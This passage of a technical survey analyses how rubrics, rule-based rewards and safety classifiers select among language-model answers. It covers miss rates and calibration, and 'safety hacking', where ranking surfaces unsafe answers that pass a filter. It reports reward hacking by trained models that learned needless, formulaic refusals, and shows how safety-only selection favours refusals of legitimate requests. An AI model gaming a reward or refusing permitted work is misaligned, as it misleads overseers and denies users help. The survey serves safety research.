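- Making the last statement mandatory and counting the others picks B, which is rude but harmless.

A large enough weight can produce the same result as a mandatory rule. If the last statement has weight w and the others have weight 1, B scores 2 + w and C scores 4, so B wins only if w is above 2. To rule out a harmful winner whatever the other verdicts are, w must exceed 4, the combined weight of the other statements.

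### Requiring every rule to pass

If good answers pass each of 20 independent rules 95% of the time, 0.95^20, or about 36%, pass them all. A check that requires passing every rule therefore rejects about 64% of good answers, even though each rule looks reasonable on its own.

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, using Claude 5.5 models as judges. In the main task, the judges graded security reports on 12 simulated cloud systems. The researchers had planted the flaws, so they knew which reports were correct. Across 12 versions of the rubric, multiplying the pass rates of the individual checks predicted the share of correct reports that passed, with an error of at most 2 percentage points.

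Random rejections mainly increase the number of draws. With p = 0.98 and 20 such rules, rejection sampling needs about three draws per answer. The problem is worse when a rule requires something that good answers don't need. Six handwritten checks passed 96% of correct reports, while twelve checks written by Claude Opus 5.5 passed 4%. Switching between three judge models changed these figures by only a few points. Nearly every model-written check that failed a correct report required unnecessary content, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. If the generator never adds that recommendation, no report will pass however many are drawn, and if it sometimes does, selection favors the reports that include it.

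Asgari and colleagues also tested generic checklists on 160 answers written by older models, half of them faithful to their source text. The first two columns of figures below are their measurements, averaged over two runs. The last two come from applying the formulas for a flawed check to a prompt where half the candidates are faithful.

| Check | Faithful answers passed | Unfaithful answers passed | Precision ceiling | Average draws |
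|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 80.6% | 11.9% | 87% | 2.2 |
| 3 checks, all must pass | 77.5% | 7.5% | 91% | 2.4 |
| 6 checks, all must pass | 55.6% | 3.8% | 94% | 3.4 |
| 10 checks, all must pass | 41.2% | 5.0% | 89% | 4.3 |

A few checks improve selection even though they reject more good answers. When an answer must pass every check, adding checks can't by itself let more answers through, so the rise from 3.8% to 5.0% is noise in the judge's verdicts. The last four checks therefore increased the number of draws without a measurable benefit.

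Allowing one failed check raised the share of correct reports that passed from 6% to 69% on a model-written rubric, but it can also let serious errors through. With a better rubric, 24 of the 72 flawed reports failed exactly one check, so allowing one failure would have passed a third of them, and it would also pass candidate C.

Asking Claude Opus 5.5 to improve the handwritten rubric made it too strict. After four rounds of review, the share of correct reports it passed had fallen from 97% to 6% in one run and 11% in another. Tests written by the model did not reveal the fault, because the judge's verdicts matched the intended ones on at least 71 of 72 test reports. One revision based on 36 reports with known labels raised the pass rate for correct reports to more than 80%. The labeled set needs enough correct reports to expose excessive strictness, because a rubric that rejects nearly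 everything is still about 89% accurate when 90% of the reports are flawed.

### Counting and weighting the verdicts

Counting yes/no verdicts gives more levels than a single pass or fail, but *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) notes that it produces many ties. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. Ratings reduced the share of tied answers in all eight settings tested but weren't consistently more accurate.

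Converting ratings back to pass/fail makes the result depend on the judge. When Asgari and colleagues required a score of 5 out of 5 on a generic scale to pass, Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 5.5 passed 56% and Opus 5.5 passed 79%.

A more serious problem with sums is that minor passes can offset a major failure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this by editing a model's answers to 300 medical cases and rescoring them. The standard score was a weighted sum of yes/no verdicts. One alternative grouped the criteria and counted a group only if all its criteria held. Another also gave each group a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that canceled the group's credit.

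| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | Groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Paraphrasing an answer changed each score by about one point, so under the weighted sum, deleting the most important advice lowered the score by no more than that. The scores are for fixed answers, so they apply directly to selection. Best-of-N with the weighted sum would tend to choose an answer that omitted the key advice but named an extra item over one that gave the advice without the extra item.

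Several training methods deal with this by prioritizing some criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for agent safety, gives a penalty score to any group in which a strict criterion fails, but it still averages the groups, so good scores elsewhere can offset part of the penalty. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) keeps a sum but asks the judge to weight each prohibition so that the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the points an answer could earn by meeting additional positive criteria. In the break-in example, that means a weight of at least 4.

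### Sparrow and Rule-Based Rewards

Sparrow is now history, but it used rule verdicts to select answers at the time of use. For each reply it drew eight candidates, four with web search results and four without. One model estimated the probability r that a candidate followed each rule, and another gave the candidate a preference score R. Sparrow returned the candidate with the highest value of

e^R / (e^R + e^M) × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n),

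where M is the average preference score on a reference set and n is the number of rules.

Because the second factor is a geometric mean, a single violation lowers it less as the number of rules grows. If a candidate scores 0.01 on one of 23 rules and 0.99 on the others, the factor is 0.81, compared with 0.99 for a fully compliant candidate. The violating candidate can therefore beat a compliant one of average appeal if people would prefer the violating candidate to an average reply about 61% of the time. If the factor were the plain product of the rule scores, the violation would reduce the candidate's score 99-fold.

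People who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Selection alone does not explain this figure, because the developers had also trained that version with reinforcement learning on the same two kinds of score. Glaese and colleagues found that reranking consistently made replies more popular and that training lowered the violation rate. The effect of selection is clearer for replies that cited evidence. Raters found these plausible and supported 68% of the time when the trained model chose between two candidates, and 78% when it chose among eight. Sparrow did not get better at resisting attacks on its rules against stereotypes, insults, and medical or legal advice, for which the researchers had collected less data.

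OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, also history now, used the verdicts for training. Mu and colleagues took the judge's probability for each statement, multiplied it by a weight and added the results to a helpfulness score. They fitted the weights on four artificial answers per prompt. For a request the model should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. For each pair, the fitting procedure minimized

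max(0, 1 + score of the worse answer − score of the better answer),

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. Suppose the helpfulness model gives candidate C a score of 3 and candidate A a score of 1. If only the statement about break-in help can separate them, its weight has to reach 3. On a new prompt, a harmful candidate would still win if its helpfulness score were more than 3 points higher than that of a harmless one.

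Human reviewers compared three trained models:

| Safety training | Answers without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Hand-set weights generally led to more needless refusals than fitted weights. Before any training, Mu and colleagues counted how often the combined score ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one. Adding the rules greatly reduced these errors for all three types of request. A designer could run the same test before using a rule score for best-of-N.

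### Rubric-based selection since 2025

Direct evidence for selecting with a rubric comes mainly from fields other than safety. Zhang and colleagues (2026) had small open models answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. A judge scored the candidates, and a larger model graded the selected answer. Selection beat a single answer in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points with 4 candidates and 17.2 points with 40. Since the final grades also relied on rubrics, the gains do not show that the answers improved by an independent standard.

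Scoring each candidate on each rule separately takes a lot of computation, because eight candidates and 20 rules require 160 judgments. Putting all the criteria into one call takes less, but it lowered the judge's accuracy in seven of eight settings and made the smaller judge more lenient.

Large candidate sets also make a judge's mistakes more likely to matter. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents were less accurate at picking a verified run over four to seven flawed ones than at picking it over a single flawed one. Some decline is expected, since a judge that gets 90% of independent comparisons right would rank the verified run above all five flawed runs in a set only 59% of the time.

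*Reasoning over Boundaries* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces SpecBench, the closest test for safety rules. It covers five uses, including children's stories and travel planning, with about 20 written rules for each. GPT-4.1 judges whether an answer follows each rule, breaks it or isn't covered by it. An answer that breaks any safety rule scores zero. Any other answer scores 0.3 plus 0.7 times the share of relevant behavioral rules it follows, so a harmful answer always scores below a safe one.

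Their best-of-15 experiment selected answers with a general reward model instead of this score. For Qwen3-14B, an older, mid-sized open model, compliance with the behavioral rules rose from 70.6% to 75.3%, but the share of answers that broke no safety rule stayed at 64%. Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest that the reward model gives more weight to content than to safety. Sampling more answers therefore does little for safety unless the score used to choose among them reflects the safety rules. Having the model reason about the rules before answering worked better. With reasoning turned on, this raised the share of safe answers from 70.0% to 76.4% and used about 1,800 tokens (short pieces of text) per prompt, compared with 14,200 for best-of-15.

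### What training results can tell about selection

Training and selection both favor high-scoring answers, so faults in a score can affect both. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training the small open model Qwen3-4B on the weighted sum raised its score on detailed medical rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on separate criteria written by physicians from 54.1 to 26.0. Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the loss. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none, so length alone does not explain the drop.

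Best-of-N with the weighted sum would shift answers in the same direction as training did, but probably by less. The trained model's answers were four times as long as the original's, while selecting from eight draws can make any type of answer at most eight times as common. Training results are therefore useful for identifying a score's faults, but not for estimating how much damage selection would do.

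### A rule that measures wording

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a rule that measures the wrong thing. They trained open models to answer questions about images and refuse harmful requests. The program detected refusals only by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "unable to". On harmful prompts, a response gained 3 points if it contained such a phrase and lost 3 otherwise. On harmless prompts, a refusal lost 1.5 points and an answer gained 1.5. On ambiguous prompts, a refusal gained 2 points and an answer only 0.5.

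The models learned to refuse too often. A larger model, acting as judge, classified 43% of the two-billion-parameter model's answers as exploiting the reward, for instance through needless or formulaic refusals. With ambiguous prompts included, the figure was 48%. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, exploited the reward in only 18% of cases, but 55% of its answers were worse than before reinforcement learning. A revised reward that removed the bonus for refusing ambiguous prompts and compared the answer's words with a reference answer lowered the largest model's rate of exploiting the reward to 12%. All the models belonged to one family, and the rates depend on the judge.

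Selecting with this rule would have a similar bias. If a generator refuses an ambiguous prompt 10% of the time, best-of-16 would return a refusal 81% of the time, because any refusal outscores every answer. The rule also fails on clearly harmful requests. Candidate C apologizes before explaining how to force a window, so it gets the same 3 points as candidate A. An answer that offered only home security advice, without any of the listed phrases, would lose 3 points.

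The statement about break-in help avoids both errors because it concerns what the answer contains. OpenAI made a similar change in training GPT-5. The reward now depends on a graded safety score for the answer multiplied by a helpfulness score, instead of on whether the model correctly refused (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*).

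## Safety classifiers used as filters

In papers on safety classifiers, a *miss* is a harmful answer that passes the filter, and a *false alarm* is a safe answer that the filter rejects. The miss rate is the false pass rate f, and the false-alarm rate is 1 − t.

### From a probability to pass or fail

Many of these classifiers are language models that write a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before writing a word, the model gives every possible word a raw score. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, convert the raw scores of the two verdicts, a for "unsafe" and b for "safe", into a probability of harm:

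e^a / (e^a + e^b).

The probability depends only on the gap between a and b, and a moderate gap already makes it extreme. A gap of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, a gap of 5 gives 0.993 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995.

Classifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict seem especially prone to extreme scores, plausibly because the reasoning has already determined the verdict. Na found that 99.8% of the scores from one such classifier, which handles both images and text, were at 0 or 1. The table shows an invented distribution with the same share of extreme scores for 10,000 answers, of which 200 are harmful.

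| Estimated probability of harm | Safe answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,700 | 5 |
| In between | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 90 | 185 |

The choice of threshold matters even though any threshold between the extremes passes about 97% of the answers. A threshold near 1 lets through 15 harmful answers, while one near 0 lets through only 5. The difference comes entirely from the twenty answers that score in between. The remaining five harmful answers have the same score as 9,700 safe ones, so no threshold can reject them without rejecting everything.

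When many answers share the top score, this also limits how far a designer can reduce false alarms. In the example, 90 of the 9,800 safe answers score 1, so any threshold that rejects anything rejects at least 0.9% of the safe answers. Na's reasoning classifier had this problem. When it could flag at most 1% of safe items, it kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful ones.

Not every classifier behaves this way. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety in Southeast Asian languages and cultures, reports that two older open models, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, were highly sensitive to the threshold and did best near 0.1, not at the usual 0.5. A third older open model, Gemma 3 27B, is a general model prompted to act as a classifier, and its results hardly changed with the threshold. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier that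 avoids the verdict word altogether. It writes no text and outputs 14 scores, one for each category of harm, and it flags an answer if the highest score reaches the threshold.

### Whether extreme scores can be trusted

A classifier's scores are calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it scores at 0.9 are harmful. The extreme scores of Na's reasoning classifier cannot be calibrated. If everything that scored 1 were harmful, a threshold just below 1 would cause no false alarms and still catch nearly as much as a threshold of 0.5. Instead, the classifier catches much less when false alarms are limited to 1%, which implies that more than 1% of the safe items scored at the very top.

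Na's label-only classifier, which does not reason first, was much better calibrated. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 4.3 percentage points, and a simple rescaling of the scores reduced that to 1.5. For the nine older open classifiers that Liu and colleagues tested on model answers, the average gap ranged from 11 to 28 points. The lowest average gap in *Safety Reconstructed* was 8.75 points, for the paper's own LLaDA-Guard.

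A classifier calibrated on a benchmark may be miscalibrated in a working system, because benchmarks usually contain a much higher share of harmful answers. Suppose half the answers in a benchmark are harmful, and 90% of the answers that score 0.9 are harmful. A score of 0.9 then multiplies the odds of harm by nine. If only 2% of a generator's answers are harmful, that score raises the odds from 2:98 to 18:98, so only about 16% of the answers that score 0.9 are harmful.

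### How many labeled answers a rare miss requires

To show that a filter misses at most 1 harmful answer in 1,000, a designer needs to test it on harmful answers, since only they provide evidence about that rate. An event with probability 1 in 1,000 has a 95% chance of occurring at least once in about 3,000 tries, so 3,000 harmful answers without a miss would support the claim with 95% confidence. If the filter misses one, the designer needs about 4,700 in total, with no further misses.

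These numbers only put an upper limit on the rate. Estimating a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within 20% requires about 100 observed misses, and therefore about 100,000 harmful answers. If 2% of the generator's answers are harmful, finding even 3,000 by random sampling requires labeling about 150,000 answers. Deliberately collecting harmful answers requires less labeling, but it measures the miss rate for that collection, which may differ from the rate for the generator's own mistakes.

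When few answers are harmful, a filter's accuracy barely depends on its miss rate. If 2% of answers are harmful, a filter that passes everything is 98% accurate. For a filter with 1% false alarms, raising the miss rate a hundredfold, from 1 in 1,000 harmful answers to 1 in 10, lowers accuracy only from 99.0% to 98.8%.

Error rates measured on small test sets are very uncertain, even when the errors are not especially rare. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that its classifier missed 6 of 369 violations and wrongly flagged 1 of 238 harmless items. The measured false-alarm rate of 0.42% is compatible with a true rate from 0.01% to 2.3%.

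Mistakes in the labels also limit how low a miss rate can be measured. If 1% of the answers labeled harmful are really safe, a perfect filter would appear to miss 10 in 1,000. Ovalle and colleagues labeled training data for Iris Content Guard with a jury of language models, which agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 83% of responses. Labels of that quality can train a useful classifier but are not accurate enough to confirm a miss rate of 1 in 1,000.

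### The injury filter of Ziegler and colleagues

Ziegler and colleagues, at the nonprofit Redwood Research, measured both the safety and the quality of answers that a strict filter let through. Their models were small and are now old. The generator, which had 2.7 billion parameters, added a fourth sentence to three sentences of fan fiction. The new sentence failed if it introduced an injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, or revealed that an existing injury was worse than it had seemed. Illness and death counted as injuries.

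The researchers trained the 304-million-parameter classifier on 166,210 excerpts that people had labeled, treating every "unsure" label as an injury. The filter rejected any sentence whose estimated probability of injury exceeded a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers asked people to compare the quality of filtered and unfiltered sentences, scored so that 50% meant no difference. They chose the strictest threshold that kept the 95% confidence interval for quality above 48%. This threshold was between 0.17% and 0.21%, depending on the version of the classifier.

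At that threshold, the filter rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. During rejection sampling, it rejected 50 to 60% of all proposed sentences. This share was higher because prompts on which few sentences pass need more draws. After 100 failed draws on a prompt, the system returned nothing.

| Filter | Misses among 2,447 injuries | False alarms | Injuries per 100,000 returned sentences | Quality against unfiltered |
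|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | about 2,400 | 50% |
| Before adversarial training | 2 | 25.5% | 3.0 | 49.3% |
| After adversarial training | 2 | 24.5% | 2.2 | 49.4% |

The filter reduced injuries roughly a thousandfold with almost no loss of quality. When calculating the injury rates, the researchers gave more weight to prompts on which few sentences passed, because the passing sentences in the test set would otherwise underrepresent those prompts. The odds factor t/f gives a similar figure of about 2.7 per 100,000.

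The rates are very uncertain, even though the test set contained 100,033 labeled excerpts. Two misses among 2,447 injuries are consistent with miss rates from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 340. For the returned sentences, the confidence intervals run from zero to 7.0 injuries per 100,000 before adversarial training and from zero to 5.6 after it. Ziegler and colleagues warn that the true uncertainty is probably larger. The four versions of the classifier missed four different sentences in total, and the researchers considered only one of them clearly injurious.

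Adversarial training adds examples that people wrote to fool the classifier, with their correct labels, to its training data. It made no measurable difference on ordinary prompts, so the thousandfold drop came from the basic classifier and its strict threshold. When contractors tried to fool the classifier, though, adversarial training raised their average time to find a new failure from 20 minutes to 44, or from 13 to 26 with a software tool. The failures they found also tended to be less severe.

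The loss of quality may be small only on this task, since a story can nearly always continue without an injury. But on a few prompts, such as one in which a character had just died in the narrator's arms, the filter rejected every proposed sentence. Ziegler and colleagues ask whether such strict thresholds would work for open-ended text in general.

### LaMDA's safety filter

LaMDA, a family of Google dialog models, used a safety filter in ordinary conversation (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, *LaMDA*, 2022). The same model wrote the replies and rated them. After it wrote a candidate reply, the system appended a label such as "UNSAFE" and read the model's probability for the rating that followed. This check took little extra computation because the model had already processed the conversation and the reply. The system dropped candidates whose predicted safety fell below a threshold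 and ranked the rest by quality.

Crowdworkers provided the safety ratings by judging 48,000 turns of dialog against a list of safety objectives. On 1,458 test turns from conversations meant to provoke unsafe replies, the share of safe replies rose from 88% for the original model to 94.6% for the version with the filter. This gain came from both the filter and further training of the generator on 800,000 turns of dialog, which the developers selected using the model's own safety and quality scores. About one reply in 19 was still unsafe, but that figure is hard to compare with the injury rates for ordinary stories because the test conversations were provocative.

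### Error rates of current classifiers

To compare current open models at the same false-alarm rate, Ovalle and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe responses, then counted the harmful responses it caught. The last column applies their rates to a generator whose answers are harmful 2% of the time.

| Classifier | Harmful responses missed | Harmful answers per 1,000 that pass |
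|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, a general model that reasons first | 51.7% | 11 |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B, a dedicated safety model | 34.3% | 7.3 |
| Iris Content Guard | 6.8% | 1.5 |

The developers used their own benchmark and chose the thresholds on the same items they used for the comparison, so the rates may be worse elsewhere. The order of the other two models is still informative. At its default threshold, GLM-5.3-Flash came second to Iris Content Guard on F1, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flagged items that are harmful. But it fell behind Shieldstral at the 5% limit because its scores cluster near 0 and 1. F1 at a default threshold is therefore a poor guide for choosing a filter that must keep false alarms low.

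Other recent comparisons also found high error rates. *Exstill* (2026) reports false-alarm rates of 17.8 to 29.2% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and two sizes of Qwen3Guard, against 9.8% for its developers' own four-billion-parameter classifier. *ExpGuard* (2026) includes average miss rates on harmful responses for three older classifiers: 58.2% for the original Llama Guard, 39.7% for the permissive version of Aegis Guard and 20.7% for the defensive version.

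An experiment in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) comes closer to actual selection. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older, fairly small open model, answered 714 prompts from benchmarks of harmful requests. An answer passed only if Llama Guard 3 gave it at least a 95% probability of being safe. With one answer sampled per prompt, a separate classifier rated 9.1% of the passing answers unsafe. That is well above the 5% maximum implied by Llama Guard 3's probabilities, though the second classifier can also be wrong.

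A classifier's error rates also depend on which model wrote the answers. Liu and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on ten older models' answers to harmful requests, and its F1 ranged from 60% on Llama 2's answers to 91% on Starling's. Part of that range reflects differences in the share of each model's answers that were harmful, since F1 depends on that share as well as on the classifier.

### Refusals pass easily

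A refusal contains nothing harmful, so almost any safety classifier passes it. A sample classifier output in *OpenGuardrails* (2025) labels one answer both "Safe" and "Refusal: Yes". Selecting for safety can therefore favor refusals, even when the request is legitimate.

Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A good answer gives a clear warning, but the generator often refuses or explains how to produce a toxic gas. In this invented example, 300 of 1,000 candidates are refusals, 150 are helpful and safe, and 550 are harmful. The safety check passes 99% of the refusals, 70% of the helpful answers and 4% of the harmful ones. It rejects some helpful answers because they mention dangerous chemicals. With a stricter threshold, it passes 99% of the refusals, 40% of the helpful answers and 1% of the harmful ones. A second check, meant to remove refusals, rejects 95% of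 them and 2% of other answers.

| Filter | Refusals | Helpful and safe | Harmful | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 15% | 55.0% | 1 |
| Safety check | 70% | 25% | 5.2% | 2.4 |
| Stricter safety check | 82% | 17% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Safety and refusal checks | 11% | 74% | 15.5% | 7.2 |
| Stricter safety check and refusal check | 19% | 74% | 6.8% | 12.7 |

The safety check alone more than doubles the share of refusals, and a stricter threshold raises it further. As with any flawed check, drawing more candidates does not change these shares. Harmful answers fall from 55% to 5%, so anyone who measured only safety would see a large improvement.

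The refusal check triples the shares of both helpful and harmful answers in the passing set. It removes the refusals that had made up most of that set, so harmful answers become a larger part of what remains, even though the check doesn't let any additional ones through. A designer who adds a refusal check therefore also needs a stricter safety check, and in this example the combination takes about five times as many draws as the safety check alone.

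Thoppilan and colleagues, who developed the dialog model LaMDA, dealt with a similar problem in measuring the quality of replies. A simple program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70% on whether its replies made sense, higher than some large dialog models. LaMDA's quality ranking therefore also considered whether a reply was specific to the conversation and interesting.

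Some safety classifiers cannot act as the second check. *Exstill* reports that Llama Guard 4 answers only "safe" or "unsafe" and has no output for refusals. Others can detect refusals fairly well. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Roblox Guard 1.0 had F1 scores of 94% and 88% on two sets of answers.

However, detecting a refusal does not show that it was needless. Suppose a prompt should be refused, and the generator gives 900 refusals and 100 harmful answers. Filtering with the first safety check alone returns a harmful answer 0.4% of the time. Adding the refusal check raises that to 8%, because it discards nearly all the refusals, which are the correct answers here.

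The second check therefore has to judge the request as well as the answer, and requests may be harder to judge. At the 5% false-alarm limit, Iris Content Guard caught 93.2% of harmful responses but only 78.6% of harmful requests. A system that used the classifier at that threshold to identify needless refusals would treat about a fifth of harmful requests as legitimate and discard refusals it should have returned.

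## Ranking the answers that pass a safety check

To choose the best of the answers that pass a safety check, a designer needs a graded score for helpfulness and a rule for combining it with the check. Different rules select different answers. Ranking by helpfulness can also make the check's rare mistakes common among the selected answers.

### Four ways to combine the two scores

Suppose the generator produces the five answers below for the earlier user who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A reward model rates each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 1, ignoring safety, and a classifier estimates the probability that each answer is harmful. The numbers are invented.

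| Answer | Helpfulness, h | Estimated harm, c | h − c | h − 3c | h × (1 − c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Warning about one pair | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| List of dangerous pairs | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| List that also names each gas | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Instructions for making the gas | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −1.85 | 0.05 |

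*Filter-then-rank* discards every answer whose estimated harm exceeds a limit and returns the most helpful of the rest. With a limit of 0.20, it returns the plain list of dangerous pairs. It discards the list that names each gas, however helpful, because that list's estimated harm exceeds the limit by 0.05.

A designer can instead subtract a penalty for harm and return the answer with the highest h − wc, where w is the weight on harm. The system returns the instructions for making the gas if w is below about 0.07, the list with gases if w is between 0.07 and 1.5, the plain list between 1.5 and 2, the single warning between 2 and 10, and the refusal above 10. A high weight leads to refusal because it heavily penalizes even the small estimated harm that a useful answer on this topic can hardly avoid.

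*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) penalizes only harm above a limit d, so the score becomes h − w × max(0, c − d). With d = 0.20, every w above 3 selects the plain list, and raising w further never leads to the refusal. The paper also shows that if helpfulness lies between 0 and R and at least one candidate is within the limit, setting w to R/ε guarantees that the selected answer exceeds the limit by at most ε. An answer that exceeded it by more would lose more than R and score below zero, while the candidate within the limit scores at least zero. The guarantee covers only estimated harm, so an answer whose harm the classifier misses can still win. With ten candidates per prompt, the paper reports more than 90% safe answers, against 60% for an earlier method, Safe RLHF. The new system also uses a different harm model, so the shape of the penalty may explain only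 part of the gain.

OpenAI used the product of safety and helpfulness scores as a training reward for GPT-5, and the same product could be used to select answers. In Yuan and colleagues' version, both scores run from 0 to 1. A severe violation has a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0, while a borderline violation only lowers the reward. With 1 − c as the safety score, the product selects the list that names each gas, which the filter rejects. A bare refusal gets a low reward because it is unhelpful. OpenAI's helpfulness score also gives credit for explaining a refusal well and offering safe alternatives, so the model can still get a high reward when it should not answer directly. In a controlled comparison with a model trained to refuse, the model trained on this reward was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones.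 The comparison tested the reward in training, so it does not show how well the product would select among finished answers.

Multiplying helpfulness by safety works only if helpfulness is never negative, and many reward models produce negative scores. An answer with a helpfulness of −4 and a safety of 0.1 scores −0.4, so it ranks above an equally unhelpful but perfectly safe answer, which scores −4. Sparrow's developers avoided this by first converting the preference score to a number between 0 and 1.

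The methods select different answers only because the harm estimate is graded. If the check gives only pass or fail, c is either 0 or 1. The product is then zero for every failing answer, and a penalty larger than the range of helpfulness scores ranks every failing answer below every passing one. Both methods therefore select the same answer as filter-then-rank whenever something passes. A bimodal harm score has nearly the same effect, since few answers have scores in the range where the methods differ.

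### Setting the price from an average limit

A suitable harm penalty, w, is hard to guess because it depends on the units of both the helpfulness and harm scores. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calculates it from a limit on average harm. The designer samples several answers to each of a small set of prompts and scores them for helpfulness (h) and harm (c). For each penalty it tries, the method weights each answer by e^((h − wc)/β), where a smaller β favors high scores more strongly, and computes the weighted average harm. A higher penalty never increases this average, so the method can find the right one by repeatedly halving the range of possible values until the average matches the limit. The system then uses h − wc as the score for best-of-N.

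Because the limit applies to an average over prompts, a single answer can exceed it. Suppose the cleaning question is one of ten prompts, and the answers selected for the other nine have an estimated harm of 0.06 each, whatever the penalty weight on harm. If the limit is 0.10, the instructions for making the gas are ruled out because they would bring the average to 0.15. The list that names each gas would bring it to only 0.08, so the lowest penalty weight that meets the limit selects that list, even though its own estimated harm is 0.25. If the limit is 0.06, the penalty weight has to rise to about 2, and the system returns the single warning.

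Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on two small, older models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. The calculated harm penalty for Llama was 0.6. In best-of-N, lower penalties let average harm exceed the limit, while higher ones met the limit but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. The calculation assumes exponential weights, but best-of-N picks the top answer, so a designer should recheck average harm at the N the system will use.

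The evidence that the selected answers are better is mixed. On 1,024 test prompts, the calibrated version had the best tradeoff between reward and harm among the methods that leave the generator unchanged, as scored by a separate pair of reward and harm models. GPT-4o-mini's ratings as a judge differed little between penalties of 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models. Both of its ratings may have reflected overall quality. But the same result would appear if the harm score measured something that an outside judge would not rate as harmful.

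### Safety hacking

None of these methods penalizes an unsafe answer that the classifier labels harmless, so it is ranked on helpfulness alone. Wachi and colleagues analyze this problem for filter-then-rank, and call it *safety hacking* when the selected answer passes the safety check but is unsafe. This can happen without an attacker if the filter passes some unsafe answers and the ranking places them above the safe ones.

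Their simplest case has two possible answers, both of which pass. The generator produces the unsafe one with probability e and the safe one otherwise, and the unsafe one has a slightly higher ranking score. The system returns the safe answer only if all N draws produce it, which has probability (1 − e)^N. It therefore returns the unsafe answer with probability

1 − (1 − e)^N.

This is the formula for coverage, with e in place of p, because the ranking selects the unsafe answer whenever it turns up. With e = 1%, the probabilities are:

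| Draws | Unsafe answer returned, highest score | Unsafe answer returned, random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 1% |

Both scores can be very accurate on average and still produce this result. Suppose the passing safety score is 0.95, and the unsafe answer gets exactly that instead of 0. The root-mean-square error of the safety score is then 0.95 × √e, which is 0.095 when e is 0.01. The helpfulness score can have an even smaller error, because the unsafe answer wins with any lead. As e shrinks, both errors approach zero, but an unsafe result is still 95% likely after about 3/e draws.

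### Which answers have the top scores

When many different answers can pass, the result depends on how often safe and unsafe ones get very high ranking scores. Let A(t) be the probability that one draw is safe, passes and scores above t. Let B(t) be the same probability for an unsafe draw. The system is certain to return an unsafe answer if no safe passing answer scores above t and at least one unsafe passing answer does. The chance that no safe one scores above t is (1 − A(t))^N. Subtracting the cases in which no unsafe one does either gives a lower bound:

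probability of an unsafe selection ≥ (1 − A(t))^N − (1 − A(t) − B(t))^N.

The bound holds for every t, so t can increase with N. On average, N × A(t) safe passing answers and N × B(t) unsafe ones score above t. If t can increase so that N × A(t) goes to zero while N × B(t) grows without limit, the probability of an unsafe selection approaches 1. If the same condition holds with A and B swapped, the probability approaches 0.

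Suppose that true quality is bounded and that the ranking score's errors follow a bell curve. If the curve is even slightly wider for unsafe answers that pass the check than for safe ones, the top-ranked answer will almost certainly be unsafe once enough answers are sampled, however rare the unsafe ones are.

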